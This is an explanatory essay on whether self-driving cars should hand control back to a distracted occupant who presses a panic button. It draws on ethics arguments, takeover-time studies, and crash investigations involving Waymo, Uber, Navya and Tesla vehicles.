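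A controller can allow for uncertainty by acting early and mildly. In her Stanford doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) developed speed control that responds to the estimated likelihood that a pedestrian will cross, and tested it in a real vehicle on a closed course. In the example above, a car that had already slowed to 16 m/s for a possible hazard would need only 16 m to stop. Its margin at 35 m would be 1.2 seconds rather than 0.5, long enough for the one-second handover. This small reduction in speed would have removed the conflict, but it would also slow the journey whenever the hazard turned out not to be real.

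Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that the principle that humans must have final authority is right in some contexts and wrong in others. They describe driving-simulator experiments in which the computer made no mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but they did not fully accept a system that blocked a lane change they were trying to make, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. A car that ignores the panic button would block its driver in the same way, and people may well resent that even when the car is right.

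### Can braking or handing back control avoid the choice?

The philosopher Patrick Lin argues that designers can't easily avoid ethical choices by making a car brake in every emergency or return control to the driver. Braking can be the wrong response on a wet road or in front of a tailgater, and a distracted driver may not have time to respond at all. In a separate work, *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014), Lin imagines a car that takes control from its driver and swerves away from five people, killing one person who was standing to the side. The manufacturer has killed someone, whereas if the car had left the driver in control, the driver would have killed five people and the manufacturer would only have let them die. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, but Lin points out that critics could still blame a manufacturer that could have saved five people and did nothing.

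The best reply on braking is Davnall's (2019) argument in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how little a car can know about the outcome. Her reasons are partly physical, since tyres have limited grip and a car cannot brake with the grip it uses for steering. If the car in the example used 6 m/s² of its 8 m/s² to turn, about 5.3 m/s² would remain for slowing down.

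That makes braking a good default, but "always" is hard to defend for a car that has some information about the space beside it. With the obstacle 20 m away, braking alone ends in an impact at 8.9 m/s. A car that could use all its grip sideways would move 2 m to the side in about 0.7 seconds, after travelling 14 m, and might miss the obstacle. A real car would need longer, because its tyres take time to respond and it has to straighten up again, so the calculation shows only that a swerve is sometimes possible. Swerving may be better if the next lane is certainly empty, but if the sensors have missed somebody there, the car hits that person at nearly full speed. Davnall's advice is strongest when the car cannot determine whether the lane is empty.

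Even if she is right, Lin's point about the choice still holds, because an engineer who adopts the rule "always brake" has decided that the driver behind should bear some of the risk. Stanford CIS's *When a robot takes the wheel, who's in charge?* reproduces a comment in which Lin says that any judgement to hit one thing in order to avoid another is a decision about values. The designer also has far more time to make that decision than a frightened driver, and so has less excuse for making it badly.

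Handing back control is a choice in the same sense, but it can sometimes be a good one. When the obstacle is 35 m away and the handover takes a second, the engineer can calculate in advance that returning control will turn a safe stop into a crash at 12.6 m/s. Lin is right that relinquishing control never lets a designer avoid the ethical question, and giving the decision to the driver doesn't excuse the engineer who chose that outcome for her. At 60 m, however, the driver still has time to avoid a crash, and if the sensors have failed, she may be the only one who can see the road.

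### Can the driver accept the risk for herself?

Another defence of the panic button appeals to personal liberty. Competent adults may climb mountains, ride motorcycles and refuse medical treatment, even when others think them foolish. If the woman would rather trust her own driving than the car's, and she understands that this may kill her, an engineer seems to have little reason to forbid it. On this view, designing the car to ignore her is paternalistic, even if it saves her life.

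The argument has some force when she is alone on an empty road and the obstacle is a fallen tree, since nobody else is likely to be hurt. It fails once other people are involved, because she can accept a risk only for herself. The driver of the van in her path has not agreed to a collision at 12.6 m/s so that she can have control a few seconds earlier, and neither has anyone who may be following her or a child who may be in the back of her car.

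Everyone who uses a road already accepts some danger from other people's driving, which is why society allows human drivers at all. A defender could use this to justify returning control to the woman, but the risk other road users accept is roughly that from a driver who is watching the road. She has just looked up from a book, and the car was about to stop safely by itself. Other road users could reasonably object to that extra danger even if they put up with the ordinary kind.

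Her own consent is also weaker than it appears. To accept a risk, she has to know roughly what it is, but she doesn't know that the car has already planned a way past the van, and she has half a second to find out. She could have consented earlier, for instance when she bought the car and chose how its button would work. That consent might be well informed, but it would still cover only her.

Lin cites a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted a personal setting for how a car makes ethical decisions, and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide. One possible setting would put the owner's life above all others. Gerdes and Thornton explain that a car designed mainly to protect its occupants tends to give little weight to avoiding pedestrians, because hitting a pedestrian injures the people inside less than hitting another vehicle does. The owner's choice could therefore endanger pedestrians,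 who have no say in the setting.

Respect for the driver's own choices therefore supports, at most, letting her command override the car's efforts to avoid objects, but not its efforts to avoid people and occupied vehicles. She could then drive into the fallen tree if she insisted. Even this limited freedom depends on the car correctly classifying obstacles. A parked van may have somebody in it, and the Cruise car did not recognise that a woman was underneath it.

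## Can a person who takes control drive safely in time?

Gerdes and Thornton had no data on whether a distracted driver can take over safely in an emergency. Researchers have since timed thousands of people taking over from automated cars. On average, people first brake or steer about 2.7 seconds after a warning or a hazard appears, and they need longer to bring the car safely under control. Nearly all of these experiments tested drivers whom the car had asked to take over, rather than people who step in unasked, as the woman with the book does when she presses the panic button.

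### From looking up to steady control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) breaks a takeover into stages. The driver perceives a warning or a hazard, works out what it means and decides what to do. She also has to put her hands on the wheel and her feet on the pedals before she can act. Some of these stages overlap, since she can reach for the wheel while still working out what she is looking at.

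Researchers can time when a driver looks at the road, puts her hands on the wheel, or first steers or brakes. The usual measure, takeover time, runs from the warning or hazard to her first intervention. In many experiments, an intervention means turning the steering wheel at least 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal through at least 10% of its travel. A startled driver could make either of these small movements without having decided where to go.

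A person who takes control quickly doesn't necessarily drive well afterwards. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fast takeover can even be a sign of danger, because people tend to respond fastest when they have to swerve or brake hard.

Zhang and colleagues counted pressing a button as taking over, along with braking and steering, so in some experiments the measured time may end when the driver presses a button. If a panic button returns control, the woman starts driving when she presses it. She has already looked up and seen the van, which is part of what the experiments time, but she still has to move her hand from the button to the wheel, find the brake with her foot and decide whether to steer or brake.

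### How long people take when the car asks them

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

They also fitted a statistical model to estimate how different conditions change the average. The model's baseline is an urgent situation in which a car at Level 3 or above sounds a request to take over. The driver is looking at something other than the road, but her hands are free and she has no other traffic to consider.

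| Change from the starting point | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| She has to allow for other road users | 2.58 s |
| There is no audible request | 2.66 s |
| The situation is moderately urgent | 2.75 s |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

The woman with the book has something in her hands, a van in front of her and no audible request. In this model, each condition multiplies the time, so her estimate is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.24, or about 4 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 80 m in that time. This extrapolation is rough because the model assumes that the effects do not alter one another, and a book is not quite the same as a phone. Some of the 4 seconds will also have passed before she presses the button, but even one remaining second would be twice the half-second margin in the earlier example of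 a car that can only just stop.

The averages are probably too favourable. Some participants did not respond at all, and the averages leave them out. Most studies also tested the same people in more than one condition, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. Someone who presses a panic button has probably never done so before. Slow drivers matter more than average ones, because they are the ones who crash, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time would be safe.

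Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used real cars. Simulators could bias the times in either direction. Participants may be more alert because they know researchers are watching, or slower to respond because nothing can hurt them.

Drivers also take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, and another in which drivers with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds to take over. The second group could presumably have responded faster but had no reason to.

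Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied this kind of unhurried change of control in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. They asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor the car until it prompted them to resume driving. The drivers were aged 20 to 52 and travelling at a simulated 70 mph, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and their times were longer and more varied when they had been reading.

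The upper end of that range shows how long a car may have to wait for people to take over at their own pace, for instance before it leaves a motorway. It is not evidence that a person needs 25 seconds in an emergency. A car designed to wait only as long as the average driver needs would rush many others.

In a 2013 simulator study, Gold and colleagues found that drivers given less warning reacted faster but less well. Drivers who had been using automation also did worse than a control group who had not. The time between the warning and when the car would crash or reach another limit is called the time budget. An early review of eleven studies concluded that a fully distracted driver could not take over successfully with a time budget of less than 7 seconds, and many researchers later used that figure.

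Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and doubt that 7 seconds is always enough. They cite evidence that drivers given 7 seconds still understand the situation poorly. The studies they compare recommend 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a good takeover. On average, drivers in these studies started to steer or brake after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time left them another 6 seconds to deal with the problem. At 20 m/s, a car travels about 173 m in those 8.65 seconds.

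Drivers do much better with an early warning. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues tested how 17 drivers handled a road-work zone on a test track after periods of automated driving. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza tested a request to take over that came 18 seconds before a possible collision. In this line of research, drivers who got the request before the hazard appeared generally controlled the car about as well as in ordinary driving. However, several looked mostly away from the road just before and after the request, so they were relying on the extra seconds.

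Takeover times can also be short in real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with average times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Many of the people who took over were probably trained test drivers watching the road. If so, the figures are a good guide to how fast a Zoox employee can stop a test car, but not to what a passenger can do.

### What happens after the first touch

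A driver who touches the brake can still crash. The best evidence on this is *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), a study of 16,446 recordings of takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers, all of whom were supervising a Level 2 system. Each recording covers the 10 seconds before and the 10 seconds after the system disengages.

Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which the driver meant to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, leaving 6,206 in which the car was keeping to its lane or following another vehicle. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system disengaged, usually by a fraction of a second. These drivers had caused the loss of automation themselves, so they did not need several seconds to respond to it.

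Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured the time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than it had in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that the conflict had not ended after five seconds in roughly a quarter of the 2,031 takeovers.

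This does not show that the drivers made things worse. Because a car cannot lose speed instantly, its time to collision may keep falling even while the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is 25 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. Braking at 2 m/s² relative to the car in front would just avoid a collision. But the time to collision starts to rise only when the relative deceleration exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, which is 4 m/s² here. A driver who brakes at 3 m/s² will avoid the collision, but the recorded time to collision will fall at first, as if the danger were increasing.

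The recordings also cannot show what the system would have done if the driver had left it alone, but they do show that the danger often continues for a second or two after a person takes control. This happens even when the person was supposed to be watching the road and chose to intervene. The woman with the book would be less prepared than these drivers. If her car stops braking as soon as she takes over, she loses its help when the time to collision is likely to be falling.

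### When the driver takes over unasked

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* describes a classification of takeovers by who starts them and whether they are necessary. The car may require the driver to take over, the driver may see that she has to, or she may just want to. A panic button is for a driver who believes she has to take over, but she may be wrong, and the car may already be responding to the danger.

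Few experiments have tested drivers who take control without being asked. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions in which the car made no request. Even these drivers were responding to a hazard that the researchers had set up, so the results don't show how often people step in when they shouldn't. In experiments that compared the two conditions, drivers responded about 0.6 seconds faster when the car made a request.

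*The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing behaviour* is, by its own account, one of the first investigations of how well people control a car after they choose to take over from the automation. Its drivers took control to pass a slower vehicle, and there was no emergency.

Two simulator studies come closer to the woman's case, because the car was already responding when the drivers decided whether to intervene. Becker and colleagues (2022) examined how people responded when a car braked hard for a vehicle that had cut in. Drivers intervened in 15.7% to 25.5% of responses, depending on the conditions, and this sometimes led to a collision. Karakaya and Bengler (2021) found that more than half of their drivers intervened during the car's minimal risk manoeuvre. These percentages may not carry over to real roads, because drivers in a simulator risk nothing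 by experimenting. But they are a reason to expect that people will press a panic button while the car is doing the right thing, especially if its manoeuvre is alarming.

Most evidence from real roads concerns people supervising Level 2 systems. Song and Shangguan (2024), in *The Moment That The Driver Takes Over*, studied 50 clips from 24 YouTubers testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. They examined, moment by moment, what the car did, how the driver reacted and how he explained it. They describe four typical reasons for taking over: the car was too close to the one in front, its speed was wrong for the place, it had misread the lanes, or it was not giving way to a pedestrian.

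Some of these interventions were small. One driver steered away from another car while he was talking, then let the system continue, explaining that he had felt "a little bit too close to that car there". Another pressed the accelerator slightly because the car had slowed to a stop in a construction zone. In a more serious case, a Tesla turned left into the lane for oncoming traffic, and the people inside had to get it out.

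Song and Shangguan did not measure takeover times, and their drivers were not typical. Several were attempting a "zero takeovers" challenge, trying to let the car drive for as long as possible without help. One kept his hands just above the wheel throughout a turn and could intervene quickly because he was expecting trouble. The videos are good evidence that an attentive person can rescue a car, but they don't show whether someone who is reading could do the same.

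People also take over for reasons unrelated to danger. In the survey reported in *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 76% of respondents said they disengaged the system when they did not trust it, and 68% when driving was fun. Grabbing the wheel therefore doesn't always mean that a person has seen a hazard. A separate panic button would at least indicate that the person is alarmed, though not why.

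### Why monitoring makes people less ready

It is difficult to make people watch the road while a car drives itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants and other automatic systems. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the automation and step in when it fails. But people are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. They also lose skill without practice, and the situations that automation cannot handle are often the hardest, so the person has to perform at her best after a long period of doing very little.

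As automation improves, drivers become less prepared to take control. A driver whose car makes a mistake every ten minutes has good reason to pay attention and gets plenty of practice at correcting it, but if the car makes only one mistake a year, she gets almost no practice and has little reason to keep watching the road.

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people keep track of changing situations, divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The woman with the book can perceive the van as soon as she looks up, and she may understand within a moment that it is in her path. But to predict what will happen, she also has to know that the left lane is empty and that the car is about to move into it, and she may not learn either from a glance through the windscreen.

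Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people choose routes in a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well than people who had done the task themselves, and they were slower to make decisions after the failure. This is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. The task did not involve steering a car, so the experiment helps explain why a driver might be slow to take over, but it can't be used to estimate how many seconds a driver would need.

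Looking at the road helps, but it isn't always enough. On test tracks, some drivers have hit an obstacle with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports that drivers in a study with Dresden University of Technology found system errors harder to detect when they had a secondary task, and that their performance varied. This matters more for a panic button than for a request to take over, because the car's alarm can alert someone who is reading, while a panic button works only if she looks up unprompted at the right moment.

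### What people notice that the car misses

None of this shows that the car is always the better judge, and people do catch some of its errors.

For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta about why they or the system ended automated driving. They described cars that braked suddenly for no reason, steered towards traffic in the next lane, misidentified lanes or ran red lights. Many took over because they expected the car to fail, often at difficult junctions, in bad weather or near objects it might not recognise, such as debris or an emergency vehicle. Some also took over because of a frightened passenger or an angry driver behind them.

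These are the users' own accounts, and 91% of the respondents were men, many of them enthusiasts whom Nordhoff recruited from online Tesla communities. If a driver takes over because she thinks the car is about to hit a kerb, nobody finds out whether it would have. Tesla has also changed its software since the interviews. They show that drivers notice real faults, but not how many of the interventions were necessary.

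Wang and Zhou provide better evidence because they could compare video of the road with the data that the car recorded. They reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the video showed the vehicle ahead, but the recorded data omitted it, included it late or did not match the video. The driver may have seen something that the system had not registered properly. Wang and Zhou are cautious about the cause because they could not see inside the manufacturers' systems, and the recorded data might not be what the car was using.

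They also compared the systems' behaviour with a model of how drivers brake, which they had fitted to 822 takeovers. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted a human driver would. This suggests that many drivers intervened because the car braked late or weakly, rather than because they vaguely disliked automation. However, an automated car with faster reactions might safely brake later than a person would.

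People have an advantage over software when a situation is hard to interpret. In one of Song and Shangguan's clips, a Tesla in Switzerland does not stop for a person in a wheelchair, and the driver takes control to let them cross. Software may detect the wheelchair but not recognize that its user wants to cross. A driver can often tell this from posture or eye contact, as Gerdes and Thornton suspected, and may have several seconds to act.

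In a 2018 comment in *Nature*, *People must retain control of autonomous vehicles*, Ashley Nunes, Bryan Reimer and Joseph Coughlin criticised lawmakers for neglecting the safety and liability problems of driverless technology and wanted people to remain involved in controlling the vehicles. The cases in which drivers caught the car's mistakes support them, since a vehicle that no human can correct will repeat those mistakes.

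But the drivers who caught these mistakes were watching the road, and most had a hand near the wheel or a foot near the brake. Their success is a good argument for giving control to an attentive person who has a few seconds to use it, but a weak one for returning the steering to the woman with the book when the car has half a second to spare, because she is not prepared as they were. She may still have seen something that the car has missed, in which case her warning is valuable even though she may not be able to drive safely in time. A design that accepts the warning only by handing her the wheel makes her steer before she is ready.

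## What happened when people took control on the road?

An attentive person with a hand near the wheel can often correct an automated car, but can also cause a crash. On 19 October 2018, a trained Waymo test driver who was watching the road took control of his van in Mountain View, California, and hit a motorcyclist. Reports on this and other crashes describe several ways human control fails, including slow reactions.

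### A swerve into an occupied lane

Waymo described a collision involving one of its vans in the *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) that it completed for the California DMV. The van was driving itself at about 21 mph when a car in the lane to its left began to move over to get round a box truck. The test driver took manual control and started to change into the lane on his right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane from behind the van to overtake. The motorcycle and the van's right rear corner collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

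Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) adds that the driver never saw the motorcyclist. According to Waymo, the van's software was tracking both the motorcycle and the car and had correctly predicted what each would do. In Waymo's simulation of the same moment without the takeover, the van slowed, moved slightly within its lane and hit nobody.

This is close to what might happen to the woman with the book. The driver noticed one hazard, did not know that the software already had a plan for it, and cancelled that plan by taking over. He was far better prepared than she would be and reacted quickly, but he made the mistake of steering into a lane without knowing whether it was empty. Braking would probably have been safer, and the crash illustrates the danger behind Davnall's argument against swerving.

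However, the claim that the software would have avoided the collision comes from Waymo, which ran the simulation, had an interest in the result, and published no speeds or distances from it. The claim is plausible, since a van at 21 mph can slow down easily. But moving right within its lane, away from the car, would also have brought the van closer to the motorcycle, and Waymo did not say how much room there was.

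### An attendant without the controls

In Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, a person on board an automated shuttle had much more time but could not prevent a collision. The shuttle, built by the French company Navya, had no steering wheel or pedals. It was carrying seven passengers and an attendant on its first day of public service. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the collision in *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*.

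The shuttle detected a lorry reversing into an alley from 45 m away and began to slow at 30 m. Navya had programmed it to stop 3 m from any obstacle. Just before the shuttle came to rest, at about half a mile an hour, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The lorry kept reversing. The attendant and the passengers waved at its driver, and the attendant banged on the window. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt.

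To drive the shuttle or sound its horn, the attendant needed a hand-held controller, which was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time. Keolis, the company that ran the shuttle, did not intend manual mode for emergencies. Yet it had told the US government, when it applied to import the shuttle, that its attendants would be positioned to take control if needed.

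The emergency stop button worked, but it was no help when the shuttle was stationary and a lorry was moving towards it. Eleven seconds is longer than most people need to take over driving when an automated car asks them to, so an attendant holding the controller could probably have at least sounded the horn.

The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the lorry driver, who had seen the shuttle and assumed it would stop far enough away for him to finish reversing. It also found that the collision happened partly because the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis then told its attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip.

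### Emergency braking left to a distracted operator

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator had ordinary controls in front of her but was not watching the road. A woman pushing a bicycle began to cross where there was no crosswalk, and the car hit and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's own data.

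| Time before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | A vehicle, outside the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | An unknown object or a vehicle, with several changes | The car continued |
| 2.6 s | A bicycle, outside the car's path | The car continued |
| 1.5 s | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
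| 1.2 s | A bicycle, in the car's path | The software began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 s | A bicycle, in the car's path | The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 s | No change | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it had trouble detecting that she was crossing the road. When it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 30 m with firm braking.

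Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Whenever a situation called for sudden or very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began.

After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if braking that hard could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, without trying to reduce the force of the impact. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had deactivated it.

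When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 m from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the most that Uber allowed, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 18 mph instead of 39 mph. But brakes take time to build up force, and with Uber's limit on how quickly they could do so, the impact speed would still have been above 30 mph.

Uber's design was the worst answer to Gerdes and Thornton's question. When the software predicted an imminent collision, it left the operator to handle the emergency without alerting her. Uber relied on her to make up for the software's false alarms, and this could work only if she was watching the road. The company's procedures required her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, but she looked back at the road only about a second before the impact.

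The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failure to guard against people becoming complacent about automation as one contributing factor. The crash is a strong argument against relying on human override alone in an emergency. It does not show that the operator should have had no override, because she might have used the controls to save the pedestrian's life if she had been watching.

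Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. Uber also let the car brake up to its limit even when a crash was unavoidable, and made Volvo's emergency braking available while the automated system was driving.

### Less than a second to respond

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so its driver must supervise it at all times. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles on motorways. NHTSA reported in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) that Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before impact.

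A car at 65 mph travels 29 m a second, and people need an average of about 2.7 seconds to start braking or steering. If these drivers had been relying on Autopilot to tell them when to act, they could not have reacted in time. But they were supposed to be supervising throughout, and in the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds. The time they lost before Autopilot gave up control therefore probably mattered more than the last second. These figures also don't show why Autopilot disengaged, or that staying on would have prevented any of the crashes.

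NHTSA had more detailed data on 11 of the crashes. All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel before the impact, but none took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before it. Nine received no visual or audible warning to pay attention until the last minute, and four of these received none at all during that period of Autopilot use. Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel, which proved a poor way to tell whether a driver was ready to take over.

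When NHTSA closed the investigation, it reported the same pattern in a larger set of crashes (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 59 of 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least 5 seconds before impact. In a related group of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the collision.

### Drivers who override without meaning to

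A driver can also switch off part of an automated system by accident. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found 111 in which the driver appeared to have cancelled Autopilot's steering unintentionally. In these cars, turning the wheel with enough force switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. The car then kept its speed and drifted out of its lane, with neither the driver nor the car steering for a few seconds.

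NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than 5 seconds after the override. The agency blamed a combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design. Autopilot resisted manual steering, then switched its own steering off if the driver persisted. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. A separate panic button might prevent this kind of accident because it is harder to press without noticing, but it would still have to be obvious which functions the button had switched off.

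A crash in Texas raises the question of whether an override always reflects what the driver wants. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police he had been using Tesla's self-driving software, according to Fortune (2026). He had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance system, but according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

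Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* quotes an earlier statement by Tesla's head of AI that the accelerator was still down after the crash. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out. The pedal data can't show whether he meant to press the accelerator, because people sometimes press it when they mean to brake, and an unconscious person's foot can rest on a pedal.

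The command rule assumes that somebody has given a command, but a car that treats every full press of the accelerator as an order will accelerate towards a house whether the driver is reckless, confused or unconscious. The Katy crash is therefore evidence against always giving the accelerator priority, whatever the final investigation finds about this driver. It is weaker evidence against a button that stops the car, because pressing that button by mistake on a residential street would usually be much less dangerous.

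### Remote operators who hit obstacles

Remote operators have also crashed after taking control. In July 2025, one of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph (Electrek, 2026). In January 2026, another remote operator took over after a monitor asked for help with navigation, and hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek counts a later crash in Houston as the third with a remote operator in control.

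Neither of the Austin takeovers was a response to an imminent collision, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the crashes that followed. Remote operators must rely on cameras and a network connection. Navya could have driven its Las Vegas shuttle from a control centre in France, but chose not to because the network delay would have made this unsafe. Delay may have contributed to Tesla's crashes, although the operators may simply have driven badly.

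### Why crash records cannot show whether override helps

These cases are a biased sample that makes human control look dangerous, because all of them ended in a crash. If the attendant in Las Vegas had sounded a horn and the lorry had stopped, the NTSB would have had no collision to investigate. If the Uber operator had looked up four seconds earlier and braked, her takeover would probably have been a routine entry in a test log.

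To judge a takeover, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. There are four possibilities:

| | The car would have crashed without the takeover | The car would not have crashed without the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **It crashed after the takeover** | The takeover failed, though it may have changed the severity | The takeover caused the crash |
| **It did not crash after the takeover** | The takeover prevented a crash | The takeover made no difference to safety |

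A list of crashes covers only the top row, and it usually does not show which column each crash belongs in. The Mountain View collision belongs in the right column if Waymo's simulation is correct, and otherwise in the left.

A list of crashes that followed a takeover cannot show whether takeovers do more good than harm, because it leaves out the crashes they prevented. Suppose people take over 10,000 times, preventing 40 crashes, causing 10 and failing to prevent 5, while the other takeovers make no difference. The list contains 15 crashes. If people had prevented only 2 crashes instead of 40, takeovers would have done much more harm than good, but the list would contain the same 15 crashes.

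The lists also miss some crashes. Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, according to NHTSA, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to US police. If a takeover turns a serious collision into a minor one, the crash may therefore not appear in the data.

Recording who was in control at the moment of impact can be misleading too. On the California DMV form, Waymo ticked "conventional mode" because its driver had already taken over. By the same rule, the Tempe crash would count as human-driven, since the operator disengaged the automation by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

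Drivers' own accounts of successful takeovers have the opposite bias, because they can include crashes that would never have happened.

### Simulating what the car would have done

Engineers can find the missing cases with counterfactual simulation, in which they estimate what would have happened if the person had not intervened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, all Waymo employees, applied it in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) to takeovers by the company's trained operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019.

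Their method has four steps:

1. They take the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment when automated driving ended, along with the sensor recordings, and run the software version that the car was using. This produces the path the car would have followed.
2. They check whether that path overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it does, they replace the other road user's recorded movements with those of a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
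4. If the simulated car still touches somebody or something, they estimate how serious the impact would have been from its speed and angle.

The third step is necessary because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The operator can see that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so she takes over and speeds up again, and the driver behind never has to brake. If the simulated car keeps slowing while the car behind follows its recorded path, the simulation will show a rear-end collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

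The study covered 6.1 million miles with an operator and 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo's cars touched another vehicle, person or object 20 times, including very minor contacts. The simulations found another 27 that would have happened if the operators had not taken over. In two of the 20 actual contacts, the operator had taken over beforehand, and the simulation suggested that the impact would otherwise have been moderately worse. Schwall and colleagues counted these two as simulated, so they report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, or 47 in total.

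On these figures, operators prevented about one contact every 225,000 miles. Many would have been slight, but five of the eight most serious collisions listed were simulated, all involving airbags. In one simulation, a driver was heading the wrong way down the road at night. The Waymo car braked to a stop in its lane, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The real operator had avoided that collision. Other road users had broken traffic rules or driven badly in all eight cases, so the software may not have been at fault, but a human still did better than it would have.

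Neither the human nor the software was always better at dealing with a vehicle passing on the right. In four of the simulated contacts, a Waymo car was slowing to turn right when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over and avoided the other vehicle, whereas the simulated car turned and was in a collision. In the Mountain View crash, Waymo's driver did not notice a motorcyclist passing on the right, though by Waymo's account the software detected the motorcyclist.

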